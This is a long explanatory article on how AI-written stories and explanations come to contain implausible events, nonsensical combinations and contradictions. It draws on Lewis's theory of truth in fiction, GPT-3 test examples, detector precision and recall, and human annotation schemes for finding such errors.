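# Commonsense errors and contradictions in AI-written stories and explanations, and how they are detected

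## What counts as an error in an invented text

Language models now write stories and explanations in prose that is usually fluent, but the content sometimes contains errors. A character dies and later appears alive, or an explanation ends by contradicting its opening. A checker can find such errors in a news summary by comparing it with the original article. An invented story has no source to compare it with, so anyone who wants to detect errors in it must first define what counts as an error.

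### How a language model writes

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Based on all the text so far, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampling routine then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. For example, after "The knight drew his", the model might give "sword" a probability of 0.70, "dagger" 0.15, "bow" 0.10 and "breath" 0.03, and spread the remaining 0.02 over thousands of other tokens, including "teapot".

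Two common settings affect how the next token is sampled. Temperature rescales the model's raw scores before they become probabilities. A low temperature favours the most likely token, and a high one makes unlikely tokens such as "teapot" more probable. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. With p at 0.96, the knight can draw any of the four things named, including breath, but not a teapot.

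No step in this cycle checks whether the knight has a sword. If he lost it two pages ago, the model's input includes the sentence about the loss, which should lower the probability of "sword" but doesn't reduce it to zero.

Story writing is a form of open-ended generation, a loose term for producing longer texts with considerable creative freedom. Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, give the example of a blog post titled "Recipes for success this Holiday season". One good post explains how to roast a turkey, and another how to survive the stress of holiday travel. The two might share almost no phrases, which makes the traditional way of scoring machine text unreliable, because it counts the words and short phrases a text shares with a reference written by a person. This method works reasonably well for translation, where good answers resemble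 each other. For stories, it gives a low score to a good continuation that differs from the reference, and it barely lowers the score for a single wrong word, such as "left" for "right", that ruins the plot.

### Hallucination

A model's false or unsupported statements are usually called hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summarization adopted it and distinguished two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something that can't be verified from the source, even if it is true. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of each. If the source says the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a summary that puts it in Rome contains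 an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds that Paris has the largest rainforest in Europe contains an extrinsic one. The term later came to include any fluent statement that contradicts the facts. To cover all these uses, hallucination can be defined as content a model states without support from its input, from what it has already written, or from the world the text describes.

The standard used for summaries, which counts anything the source doesn't support as an extrinsic hallucination, fits fiction poorly. If a user asks a model for a ghost story set in a lighthouse, the request doesn't support the keeper's name, the storm, the ghost or almost anything else in the result, so the whole story would count as a hallucination. *Theoretical Foundations* says additions may be acceptable or even required in creative work, as long as they agree with general world knowledge and introduce no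 false facts. The ghost would still count as an error, because it conflicts with general world knowledge.

Liu and colleagues propose a better approach, which is to specify in advance the world a text should be judged against. Their framework has three parts: a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of that world is available to the model, and a policy for resolving conflicts between sources. The framework classifies each claim in the output as true, false or unknown, and counts the output as a hallucination if at least one claim is false. In their opening example, a model is given the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call that reply a hallucination, while one who studies factual questions would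 call it correct, because they assume different reference worlds.

Most of the difficulty in defining errors in invented text goes away if unknown details don't count as errors. A lighthouse keeper's name, for example, is unknown until the model writes it, and from then on it is true in the story. A practical difficulty remains, because a new story doesn't come with a reference world to check it against. The detector has to build one from the sentences as they come and from the background knowledge and assumptions readers bring to the story.

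### Three standards

A sentence in an invented text can conflict with real-world facts, with common sense, or with what the text has already established. Dou and colleagues, who built a scheme for ordinary readers to mark errors in machine-written news, give an example of each. A sentence about the Japanese prime minister Justin Trudeau gets a fact wrong. "The dress was made at the spa" is a commonsense violation, even though it contradicts no encyclopedia entry. Such a violation is a statement or event that conflicts with what nearly everyone knows about how things, people and situations work. The third example says that Amtrak, the American railway, plans to lay off many employees but has no plans to cut employee hours. This is classed as a contradiction, meaning two passages of one text that cannot both be true in the world the text describes. The Amtrak plans conflict only if readers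 count layoffs as a cut in hours, since a railway can dismiss half its staff and leave everyone else's hours unchanged. Many contradictions depend on an unstated assumption of this sort.

Fiction mostly doesn't have to match real-world facts, so a novelist may place Trudeau in Tokyo. Common sense still applies by default, so dresses don't come from spas unless the story sets that up. Nearly every text must also be consistent with its own earlier statements. The common-sense default is hard to apply because it is unclear how much of the ordinary world holds in a story that never mentions it.

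### Truth inside a story

In the classic answer, the philosopher David Lewis (1978, *Truth in fiction*) analysed the phrase "in the fiction f" using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. The relevant worlds are those where someone tells the story as known fact rather than as fiction. Defining truth in the story as truth in all of these worlds is too weak. Badura and Berto (2018), in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, point to the last meeting of Heathcliff and Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, where Brontë does not describe Heathcliff's clothes, so nothing in the text rules out a clown costume.

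Lewis ranked possible worlds by how similar they are to ours. On his Analysis 1, a claim is true in a story if some world where the story is fact and the claim is true differs less from our world than any world where the story is fact and the claim is false. It is therefore true in their stories that Heathcliff wears sensible clothes and that Holmes has a liver. No particular size is true of Holmes's liver, because nothing favours one size over another.

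The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes an odd consequence of Analysis 1. In "The Adventure of the Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a snake climbed down a bell-rope and killed the victim. If Conan Doyle had in mind a species that in fact cannot climb ropes, then the nearest world to ours is one where Holmes got the case wrong, which no reader believes. Lewis's Analysis 2 therefore measures distance from the worlds that fit the overt beliefs of the community where the story originated, meaning beliefs that more or less everyone shares, that more or less everyone thinks everyone shares, and so on. Doyle's readers believed that the snake could climb the rope, so Holmes is right under Analysis 2.

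Analysis 2 also has problems. It implies that God exists in every Victorian novel that leaves the matter open, because Victorian England was overtly theistic. Similarly, the Sun may circle the Earth in a medieval tale even if no one mentions it, and a checker that relies on modern astronomy would report an error that the tale does not contain. For a story that a model wrote recently, the community of origin is presumably whoever asked for it.

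Readers also carry facts over from other stories. Zombies stumble rather than run, even in a story that never describes how they move, and neither analysis explains why. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested that audiences pool what they have learned through make-believe from many storytellers. On this view, a dragon called Scrulch breathes fire because dragons in other stories do.

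Futility Closet's *A Double Man* (2022) notes that Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in *A Study in Scarlet* and in his leg in *The Sign of Four*. If he has only one wound, no possible world fits all the Holmes stories, and on the analyses above every claim becomes trivially true in them, including that Holmes was a short-order cook. Lewis proposed dividing an inconsistent story into consistent versions and asking what is true in those. His earlier method, intersection, counts a claim as true only if it holds in every version, so it is true that Watson has a wound, but neither claim about where it is counts as true. By 1983 he thought this gave up too much and preferred union, which counts a claim as true if it holds in at least one version. It is then true that Watson has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both.

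Union suits error detection better, I would not say for philosophical reasons but for practical ones.

When two sentences in an invented text contradict each other and both remain in the text, the error is the conflict between them. A detector has to find that conflict, and an editor has to fix it.

### The continuity error, formally

Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, turn Lewis's account into a definition that a program can aim at, and they use it to build a benchmark of stories with plot holes. Their target is the continuity error, a contradiction between a later passage and something the story established earlier. They treat it as the most general kind of plot hole, since out-of-character behaviour and impossible events also break with what the story has laid down. Write f for a story and F for the set of propositions that are true in it. A proposition φₑ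 in F is a continuity error if

isTrue(f, F \ {φₑ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φₑ)

In words: strike φₑ out and keep everything else. If the remainder implies that φₑ is false, φₑ is an error.

Suppose F contains three propositions about Watson: he has exactly one war wound, he has a wound in the shoulder, and he has a wound in the leg. If we remove the third proposition, the other two don't imply by logic alone that his leg is sound. Futility Closet reports a theory that Watson was bending over when the bullet struck, so it passed through his leg and lodged in his shoulder. That would be one wound in two places, so under the strict definition there is no error.

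Most readers rule the theory out because they believe that a single wound is in a single part of the body, although the stories never say so. Ahuja and colleagues therefore extend the definition so that the remainder of the story can be combined with the reader's background beliefs, provided that each belief passes Lewis's test. A belief passes if the nearest world where the story is fact and the belief holds is closer to the world as the reader takes it to be than the nearest world where the story is fact and the belief fails. Once φₑ is removed, nothing in the Holmes stories contradicts the belief about wounds, so it passes. With that belief added, the remainder implies that the leg is unwounded, which makes the leg wound a continuity error.

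The definition does not determine which sentence is the error. By the same reasoning, the statement about the shoulder could be the error, and so could "exactly one wound", since the two locations contradict it. Treating the later passage as the error is a sensible convention, because readers learned about the shoulder first.

### Talking dogs, liars and an empty box

The extended definition depends on judging correctly which beliefs still apply in a story, and fairy tales make this difficult. In one tale that Ahuja and colleagues use, a merchant's dog called Kulloo talks, dies, and reappears in court to save his master's life. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model since superseded, reported the reappearance as an error on the grounds that the story had established nothing supernatural, even though Kulloo had been giving his master advice since the opening.

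"Dogs don't talk" plainly fails the test, since the story contradicts it. "The dead stay dead" is harder to reject, because the nearest world with a talking dog may well be one where dead dogs stay buried. Similarity to the ordinary world alone therefore favours the model's mistaken verdict. That similarity is outweighed by genre, since faithful animals return in other tales, and by Kulloo's own promise to save his master again. Genre can also make a talking animal an error. When models retold old tales in modern settings, a horse might still talk to its owner without anyone reacting, which Ahuja and colleagues count as an error.

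Characters' lies need different handling. In a Norwegian tale, a traveller's white bear chases a pack of trolls out of Halvor's cottage. A year later, a troll calls from the wood to ask whether Halvor still has his big cat, meaning the bear, and Halvor replies that she is at home under the stove with seven kittens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this time with a second model checking its answers, flagged this reply as an error because the bear belonged to the traveller, but Halvor is bluffing. F should record that Halvor tells the troll he has the cat, not that he has it. A program that copies every line of dialogue into its list of facts will find contradictions wherever characters deceive each other, which happens in most plots.

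Sometimes the narrator lies. Lewis discusses a song in which a stockman named Ugly Dave boasts that he is "duke of every blasted thing", and argues that in the song, Dave is lying. Badura and Berto assume by default that narrators are reliable, and set the exceptions aside. Most detectors will have to do the same, so they will make mistakes on novels such as Nabokov's *Pale Fire*, whose narrator readers learn to distrust.

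Deliberate absurdity is the hardest case. In Graham Priest's story "Sylvan's Box", the narrator opens a box that is completely empty and has a figurine in it. This contradiction is the point of the story, but the methods of union and intersection cannot capture it because neither makes a contradiction true. Some philosophers keep the story consistent by supposing that the narrator is mistaken. Badura and Berto reply that this fits the text poorly, because the narrator checks the box by touch and a colleague confirms what he perceives. They admit impossible worlds instead, but do not let one contradiction make everything true, so it doesn't follow that the narrator is levitating. Lewis resisted this approach because it needs a line between subtle and blatant impossibilities, and he wrote to Priest that he did not understand that line. No detector has a formula for it either. When the author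 is a language model, the prompt is probably the best evidence of whether a contradiction is deliberate. A contradiction should be judged more leniently in a story requested as surreal than in a detective story.

### Explanations

Unlike a story, an explanation is about the real world, so stating something in it does not make it true. A novel could open with "Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2023" without error. In an answer to a factual question, the same sentence is false because Jon Fosse won that year, and Liu and colleagues use it as a standard example of hallucination. All three standards therefore apply fully to explanations. In principle, a checker can compare an explanation with the real world, but Liu and colleagues concede that nobody has a complete record of it, so evaluators use a bounded substitute such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. Many explanations also make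 claims about why the model gave its answer, which no encyclopedia covers.

### Scoring a detector

Entailment models and judge models do much of the automatic checking. An entailment model takes two sentences and classifies the first as implying the second, contradicting it, or neither. A researcher can check a story by running every ordered pair of its sentences through the model, which means 2,450 pairs for a 50-sentence story. The model processes each pair without the rest of the story, so it may label Halvor's bluff and a sentence about the bear's real owner as a contradiction. A judge model is a language model prompted to find or rate errors in a text. It can use the whole story as context, but it can also misinterpret that context, as happened with Kulloo.

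To measure how well a detector works, researchers need stories whose errors they already know. They usually get them by deliberately planting errors, called injected errors, in sound texts. Suppose a researcher takes 40 stories and plants one error in each of 20. A detector flags 25 stories, and 15 of those contain a planted error. Precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall, the share of real errors that the detector reports, is 15 out of 20, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

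A detector that flags all 40 stories without reading them has a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.50 and, like the first detector, an F1 of 0.67. An F1 score therefore means little without the precision, the recall and the share of flawed stories in the test. Tests with planted errors also assume that the unaltered stories are sound, but human authors make continuity errors too, as Watson's wound shows. Some of the first detector's ten false alarms may therefore have flagged real errors.

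## Impossible events, nonsensical combinations and contradictions, and why models write them

When researchers plant errors in test stories, it makes sense to use the kinds that models make unprompted. One annotation scheme divides these into ten categories and another into nineteen, but three broad kinds cover most of them. An implausible event is one that readers can picture but know wouldn't happen, such as a man sawing a door in half to get a table through the doorway. A nonsensical combination joins words or ideas that don't go together, as when a man forgets his hair. Both are commonsense violations. A contradiction involves two passages, each of which may make sense on its own.

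Many of the best-known examples date from August 2020, soon after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. Marcus and Davis published the results of 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They wrote the openings of short everyday stories, usually breaking off in mid-sentence, and Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access to GPT-3, used it to continue them. He ran most prompts twice, once at temperature 0, where GPT-3 always picks the most probable next word, and once at settings he preferred, which produced livelier text. Marcus and Davis then labelled each continuation a Success if it was reasonable, a Failure if it clearly wasn't, and Flawed if it was nearly right or barely possible.

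They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed continuations, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out every prompt that the game handled well, and didn't record how many. Several of the remaining tests are near-duplicates. The collection therefore can't show that GPT-3 got common sense right 45 per cent of the time, and is more useful as a set of examples of GPT-3's errors.

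### Implausible events

Some of GPT-3's continuations give things the wrong properties. In one, flour soaked in the rain overnight becomes usable again after someone puts a fan on it. In another, an astronaut on the Moon hears a loud sound. In a third, a parent helps a child fold a finished jigsaw puzzle to fit it in a drawer.

Others use an object in a way that is impossible. In one prompt, a host wants to get a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow. GPT-3's solution was to remove the door. It wrote, "You have a table saw, so you cut the door in half," and then had the host take off the top half. Marcus and Davis point out that a table saw is built into a work table, so nobody could use one on a door that is still in place, and that removing the top half would be pointless anyway.

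A subtler version has the right outcome for the wrong reason. For example, a fourth-grade boy can't borrow his father's trousers because his father is wearing the only clean pair, or a rubber band won't replace a broken belt because there are no rubber bands. The real obstacle in both cases is size, since the trousers would be too big for the boy and a rubber band would be too small to replace the belt.

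Broken social norms are harder to judge. Marcus and Davis marked two restaurant continuations as failures: one in which a diner with no spoon for his soup asks his neighbour to share one, and another in which a waiter who has been asked for a spoon brings a butter knife. The waiter would fit in a comic story, though, and Marcus and Davis allowed for genre elsewhere. They marked a hungry cat that thinks of going to the market as flawed rather than as a failure, because people so often talk about animals as if they were human, and they accepted that toy soldiers might be angry in a fantasy. Ahuja and colleagues had the same difficulty with their talking dog.

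Some errors are omissions. In one story, a thirsty person with a blocked nose absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of bleach into some cranberry juice and takes two gulps. GPT-3 continued, "It tastes OK." Marcus and Davis called this an error of omission and labelled it Flawed. In a longer story, the poisoning might come a paragraph later, so a sentence-by-sentence detector would need a rule for how long to wait before flagging the omission.

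### Nonsensical combinations

Older and weaker systems write the most obvious nonsense. In *The Steep Road to Happily Ever After*, Modi and Parde (2019) examined three programs that wrote a five-sentence story for five photographs. They sorted the errors into eleven categories, several of which are nonsensical combinations. They list "the plane was very excited to be at the location" under "personification". They list under "absurdity" a story that includes "i bought a new car . this is a picture of a cat" and ends by calling something a favourite gift.

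The category "ghost entities" covers people whom a story mentions but never introduces. One story begins with a lady smiling for the camera and continues, "she was so happy to see her," though no second woman has appeared. The photograph may well have shown one, but someone reading only the text can't tell who "her" refers to. Novelists deliberately open chapters with a "she" whom they name a few pages later, so the pronoun is an error only if the story never says who she is.

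Guan, Huang and colleagues (2020) collected further examples in *A Knowledge-Enhanced Pretraining Model for Commonsense Story Generation* while trying to improve GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. The man who forgot his hair comes from one of the rival systems they tested. In a story from their own model, the opening sentence says that a man was on thin ice with his job. In the continuation, he holds his breath the entire time and gets so cold that he freezes in his tracks. These details fit real ice, but the opening used "thin ice" as a figure of speech.

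Figures of speech also make this kind of error hard to define, because ordinary English is full of phrases that are nonsense if taken literally, such as "a loud tie" or "a heavy silence". A checker that flagged every such phrase would wrongly mark lines in most poems as errors.

### Contradictions

Contradictions about time are easy to find in the GPT-3 tests. In one prompt, a narrator whose meeting started at 3:30 needs to catch a 4:30 train. In one continuation, he reaches the station at 4:05, is upset that he won't make the train, and luckily catches the 5:00 instead. Another prompt said that the composer Erik Satie died in 1925 and asked, in effect, when someone could have photographed him with three other composers, and GPT-3 put the photograph in 1926.

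Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a prompt saying that at the time of your birth, your mother was in Barcelona and your father was in Tokyo. At temperature 0, GPT-3 correctly wrote that you were born in Barcelona, but then added, "You have never been to Barcelona." Marcus and Davis were looking for such errors, but they overlooked this one and labelled the response a Success, presumably because they were testing the birthplace.

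Another answer counted among the 71 successes contradicts itself about size. You want to post an eight-inch plate, and your only box measures twelve inches by twelve by four. GPT-3 wrote that you would have to use "a box that is too small", and in the next sentence that you would need a lot of packing material to fill the empty space. AREL, one of the photograph programs, contradicted itself more directly, writing "the streets were empty" and then immediately "the streets were full of people".

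In a contradiction of cause, the events may be possible, but one doesn't follow from the other. One prompt given to GPT-3 said that Anna had studied for days and Lucy had hardly opened the book, and ended with "Not surprisingly, therefore,". GPT-3 continued that Lucy did fine and Anna did poorly. That result is possible, but it doesn't follow from how much each of them studied, as "therefore" implies. Guan and colleagues found related failures in the order of events. In a story by a version of GPT-2 that they had trained on short stories, the narrator got a flat tyre and stopped driving, and the next line was "I drove to the party and had a great time." A reader can make sense of this by supposing that he changed the wheel.

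Characters in AI-written stories can also know things they have had no chance to learn. GPT-3 did well on the clearest test of this. Andrea wonders whether Hector is wearing the shirt she gave him but can't see it, and the model had to fill in what was blocking her view. It wrote "a jacket" on one run and "a parka" on the other. It would have made the error if Andrea had then complimented him on the shirt while his coat was still buttoned.

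### Two early counts

Guan and colleagues came closest, among these early studies, to counting errors by kind. They had several systems continue the opening sentences of 200 five-sentence stories. Three paid annotators then compared their own model's version with a rival's and voted on which was more logical. The researchers afterwards read all the losing stories in the comparisons with two strong rivals, a system called Fusion and the GPT-2 trained on short stories, and gave each loser one label. Their own model lost 111 of its 400 comparisons. Guan and colleagues report percentages of all comparisons, which convert to these counts:

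| Main error in the losing story | New model (400 comparisons) | Fusion (200) | GPT-2 trained on stories (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting logic | 55 | 44 | 49 |
| Unrelated events or entities | 45 | 32 | 31 |
| Repetition | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| Chaotic scenes | 4 | 27 | 9 |
| All losing stories | 111 | 114 | 102 |

Conflicting logic, meaning a wrong cause or a wrong order of events, is the most common error in every column. The better systems wrote few scenes that nobody could follow, and their remaining bad stories mostly had sentences that made sense separately but not together. The counts don't measure error rates, because a story with a contradiction went unlabelled if it beat a worse one. Each of the new model's 200 stories was also in two comparisons, so a single bad story can appear twice among the 111.

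Modi and Parde give frequencies mainly for the most common faults in the photograph stories. AREL repeated sentences in 19.7 per cent of its stories, and 29 per cent had sentences that read like isolated captions. They give no figures for contradictions, absurdities or ghost entities. To find bad stories, they looked mainly at those with low scores for word overlap with human-written versions, which is a poor measure of whether a story makes sense. They knew this and printed some good stories with low scores as examples. However, one of the stories they presented as good contains a nonsensical combination, a Halloween party at which the Christmas tree was the best part of the day.

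### Unlucky draws

The simplest cause of these errors is the random draw that picks each token. If each draw had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a word that damages the sense, a story of n tokens would contain no such word with probability 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 for 5,000. Real draws are not independent, and the chance varies from token to token, but the calculation shows why errors become much more likely as stories get longer.

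A badly sampled word also stays in the text, and the model predicts later words to follow from it. With more random sampling settings, GPT-3 continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by writing that the cigarette kept falling on the floor, and that this was when "he" decided to found the Cremation Association of North America, a major provider with 145 locations. Once the association's name was in the text, a corporate description was a likely continuation.

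Chance can't be the whole explanation. At temperature 0, where nothing is drawn at random, GPT-3 also failed more than a dozen of the tests, including the one with the sawn door.

### Familiar patterns

The cranberry juice tests suggest that GPT-3 could predict harm without distinguishing dangerous substances from safe ones. Marcus and Davis varied the substance that the thirsty person pours into the drink. At temperature 0, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital after bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant, and all three answers were counted as successes. But when they tried grape juice, GPT-3 wrote "You are now dead," and on a rerun it added a moral about knowing what you drink.

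The four prompts share almost every word, including the absentminded pouring, the blocked nose and the thirst. Stories with those details usually end in poisoning, and that pattern seems to have outweighed the mention of grape juice, which is harmless and should have ruled that ending out. If so, the three successes are weak evidence of what GPT-3 had learned about bleach. The mistake is partly understandable, since a human author who mentions that a character can't smell a drink is usually hinting that something is wrong with it.

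Guan and colleagues measured a related weakness in GPT-2. They took relations such as "car accident causes injury" from a database of everyday knowledge and wrote three versions of each, two correct and one with the wrong relation, such as "car accident is driven by injury". They then tested whether GPT-2 gave the wrong version the lowest probability. Unmodified GPT-2 did so 39 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. It had evidently learned that accidents and injuries go together but had hardly learned which causes which, and a model with this weakness will write stories that put related events in the wrong order.

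Training on more than a million sentences made from such databases raised the figure to 67 per cent. It also improved the stories. Annotators preferred the logic of the full model in 48 per cent of comparisons with a version that lacked the added knowledge, and preferred that version in 29 per cent. The full model was also trained to tell real stories from ones with shuffled, replaced or repeated sentences, and leaving out this training made the stories worse by about as much, so missing knowledge was one of several causes.

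How often a word appears in a model's training text may also matter. Given an opening about seeing the results of an accident from a bus, GPT-2 wrote about drivers and passengers and ignored the accident. Guan and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that this could be because "accident" appeared less than 7 per cent as often as "bus" in the training text.

### Losing track of people and things

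AREL could describe the streets as both empty and crowded because it wrote its five sentences in parallel, each for its own photograph, without using one sentence to write another. Modi and Parde blame this design for some of the contradictions and much of the repetition, and recommend feeding each finished sentence back into the program before it writes the next.

Another of the programs, GLACNet, suppressed repetition by making a word less probable each time the story used it. This worked, but the program then followed "the beach was nice" with "the beaches were amazing". Modi and Parde assume that the penalty on "beach" made it switch to the plural. Summers-Stay's settings for GPT-3 included the same type of penalty. A story has to keep repeating the names of its people and things, so such a penalty makes it harder to keep the story consistent.

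Current language models have an entire short story in their input as they write, so they can't miss an earlier sentence the way AREL did, but they still have to work out what it implies. For example, the next sentence can mention "the dog" after "Arthur owns a dog", but not after "Arthur doesn't own a dog". Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on such contrasts in *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*. The models were somewhat sensitive to the difference, but not systematically, and they had trouble when a passage mentioned several things. A model with this weakness will sometimes write that Arthur is walking his dog after writing that he doesn't own one, which introduces a ghost entity into the story.

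Objects in a story also move and change, and a model has to keep track of them. *Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gave models a description of some boxes and their contents, followed by a series of changes, and had them state what each box contained at the end. Of the models tested without special training, only those in the GPT-3.5 family, which had trained on large amounts of computer code, could follow the changes. Those models are long out of date, but the task is still a fair small-scale version of keeping track of an object, such as a murder weapon, through a novel.

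### Guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a more general explanation of false statements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They relate writing a valid statement to the easier task of recognizing one, and prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in recognizing. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern and can only be memorized. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they predict that a model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They argue that false statements persist after later training because most tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so models score better by guessing.

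Little of this argument applies to fiction, because a model can't guess wrong about a detail it is making up. It does apply to real facts that a story borrows, such as the year of a battle. It applies only weakly to common sense, because countless texts, not just one, imply that dropped plates break.

Continuity errors fit this explanation least well, because the fact the model contradicts is in its own input, a few paragraphs back. The theorem can still apply if "valid" means consistent with the story so far. It then implies that a model that can't reliably recognize an inconsistent continuation will sometimes write one. That is true, but it doesn't explain why the model fails to recognize the inconsistency. The model's reliance on patterns and its tendency to lose track of entities explain that better.

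### Nonsense questions, nonsense answers

Some people thought tests from this period were unfair to GPT-3. Kevin Lacker had asked it absurd questions and received serious answers, including that it takes two rainbows to jump from Hawaii to seventeen. The blog post *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* reports Nick Cammarata of OpenAI's response that the answers depend on the text before the questions. GPT-3 generates a likely continuation of a document, so if every question in a transcript gets a confident answer, the next one probably will too, however silly it is.

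Cammarata added an introduction saying that the AI answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense. The post extended this with more examples and put 15 new nonsense questions to GPT-3, which rejected 14. The exception was a question about the volume of a square, which plenty of people would also try to work out. GPT-3 also accepted 24 of 26 sensible questions, not counting those nobody could answer, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on a particular day.

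This is good evidence that GPT-3 could often distinguish sense from nonsense, and that Lacker's prompt had given it no reason to. The method was brittle, though. At first GPT-3 rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because both example questions beginning with "How" were nonsense. Adding two sensible ones fixed this. GPT-3 also rejected a question about where people learn to play the piano, after the prompt included an example about rocks learning to play. The new introduction did little for physical common sense, since GPT-3 still answered that a bulldozer can fit inside a breadbox.

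Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was really separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and tested this by giving it a third option, "I don't know", for meaningful questions that it couldn't answer. GPT-3 classed the question of whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system as nonsense, although counting both would answer it. It correctly said that a solar eclipse would be visible in Buffalo on 8 April 2024, but wrongly said that there would be another the day before. Davis concluded that GPT-3 did better than chance on a very small sample but was "certainly not reliable".

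Prompts may account for much of the nonsense in AI-written stories, but not all of it. When a user supplies an opening with an impossible premise, the model should go along with it, because that is what the user has asked for. However, GPT-3 also wrote that somebody born in Barcelona had never been there, which no prompt had called for.

### Common sense in 2026

Those models are now several generations old, and leading models rarely fail a short question about spoons or boxes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people would find easy. Like Marcus and Davis, the Google researchers selected for difficulty. They kept an original question only if at least one of five recent models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then grouped the prompts into families of four close variants.

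The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single attempt. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right consistently, across repeated attempts and all the variants in a family, the average for those five fell to 85.8 per cent. Yet each of the five could find the right answers for every family when given several tries, so they were able to solve the problems but didn't do so reliably. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning before answering helped far more with text than with pictures.

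That is encouraging for written stories, but the evidence is limited. Only 16 of the 544 prompts test commonsense and physical reasoning, and another 8 test cause and effect, so the headline scores mostly measure other things. Each prompt also has one right answer, whereas a long story gives a model hundreds of chances to make a mistake without anyone asking it a question. Small lapses in consistency therefore matter more in a story than they would in an exam.

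*Plausibility as Commonsense Reasoning* (Karakaş, 2026) tests whether language models use common sense when no question calls for it. The test relies on an ambiguity in Turkish that English can roughly reproduce with "the bodyguard of the model who ran away from reporters". Grammar allows either person to have run, but a fashion model is more likely to flee reporters than a bodyguard is. Karakaş wrote 40 sentences of this form. Plausibility favours the first person named in the English version in half of them and the second in the other half. The 86 native speakers whose answers counted chose the first person named 65.2 per cent of the time when plausibility favoured that reading and 26.3 per cent when it didn't, a difference of 38.9 points.

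Karakaş tested the language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to two continuations, one for each reading. A small Turkish version of GPT-2 didn't shift at all. A 1.5-billion-parameter model adapted for Turkish reasoning shifted by 10 points in the right direction. Qwen3, a multilingual model with 30 billion parameters, shifted by 20 points in the wrong direction, but it was tested on only 20 of the sentences. With so few items, none of these shifts in the choices is statistically distinguishable from zero.

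Karakaş tested only three models, too few to support the subtitle's claim that humans succeed and large language models do not, and concedes that the strongest Turkish-capable systems are missing. Neither this experiment, which tests how models interpret a sentence, nor Humanity's First Exam has a model write a story. But Karakaş suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge and fail to apply it, which matches what Kelly and colleagues found in much stronger systems. This would also explain why a model that can correctly describe what happens to wax in hot liquid might still write the second sentence of the story below.

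### Three errors in six sentences

This story contains one error of each kind:

> Marta, who had never married, closed the bakery at six and walked home through the snow. She heated some soup and stirred it with a candle until it boiled. The radio was playing an old waltz. The waltz was two kilograms long, and she knew every note. She washed her bowl and wrote out the next day's orders on the back of an envelope. At ten she went to bed, taking care not to wake her husband.

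The candle is the implausible event, since it would melt into the soup. The two-kilogram waltz is a nonsensical combination. The last sentence, about the husband, contradicts the first. This is the hardest of the three errors to catch, because the last sentence makes sense on its own.

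## Finding errors by human reading

If a story says that Marta never married but mentions her husband in the last sentence, a reader who remembers the first statement will notice the contradiction. This takes no technical skill, and researchers usually treat careful human reading as the standard for judging automatic detectors. But readers skim, forget and disagree, so they need instructions on what to mark and how.

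Dou and colleagues published such a procedure, Scarecrow, in 2021 and revised it in 2022. Other researchers had just found that crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, could no longer reliably tell GPT-3's writing from a person's. Dou and colleagues suspected that such workers could still find GPT-3's mistakes if asked to point out each one instead of judging the text as a whole.

### Marking a paragraph

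Each reader sees the first sentence of a news article and a paragraph that continues it. The paragraph comes either from a language model or from the original article, and the reader doesn't know which. For each problem, the reader does four things:

1. Select the smallest faulty span, which can be a single word. For a repetition or a contradiction, the reader also selects the earlier passage that it repeats or contradicts.
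2. Choose one of ten types.
3. Rate the severity from 1 (almost no effect on quality) to 3 (the text is very hard to understand).
4. Explain the problem in a few words.

Five of the types are language errors: grammar and usage, redundant, incoherent, self-contradiction, and off-prompt, which covers text that strays from the opening sentence or contradicts it. Three are factual errors: bad math, encyclopedic and commonsense. The last two, technical jargon and "needs Google", cover claims that an ordinary reader couldn't check without help, rather than errors.

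In one training example, close to 100,000 astronauts live and work high above the South Pole. A reader should mark this as a commonsense error because everyone knows the number is far too high, even if they don't know the right one.

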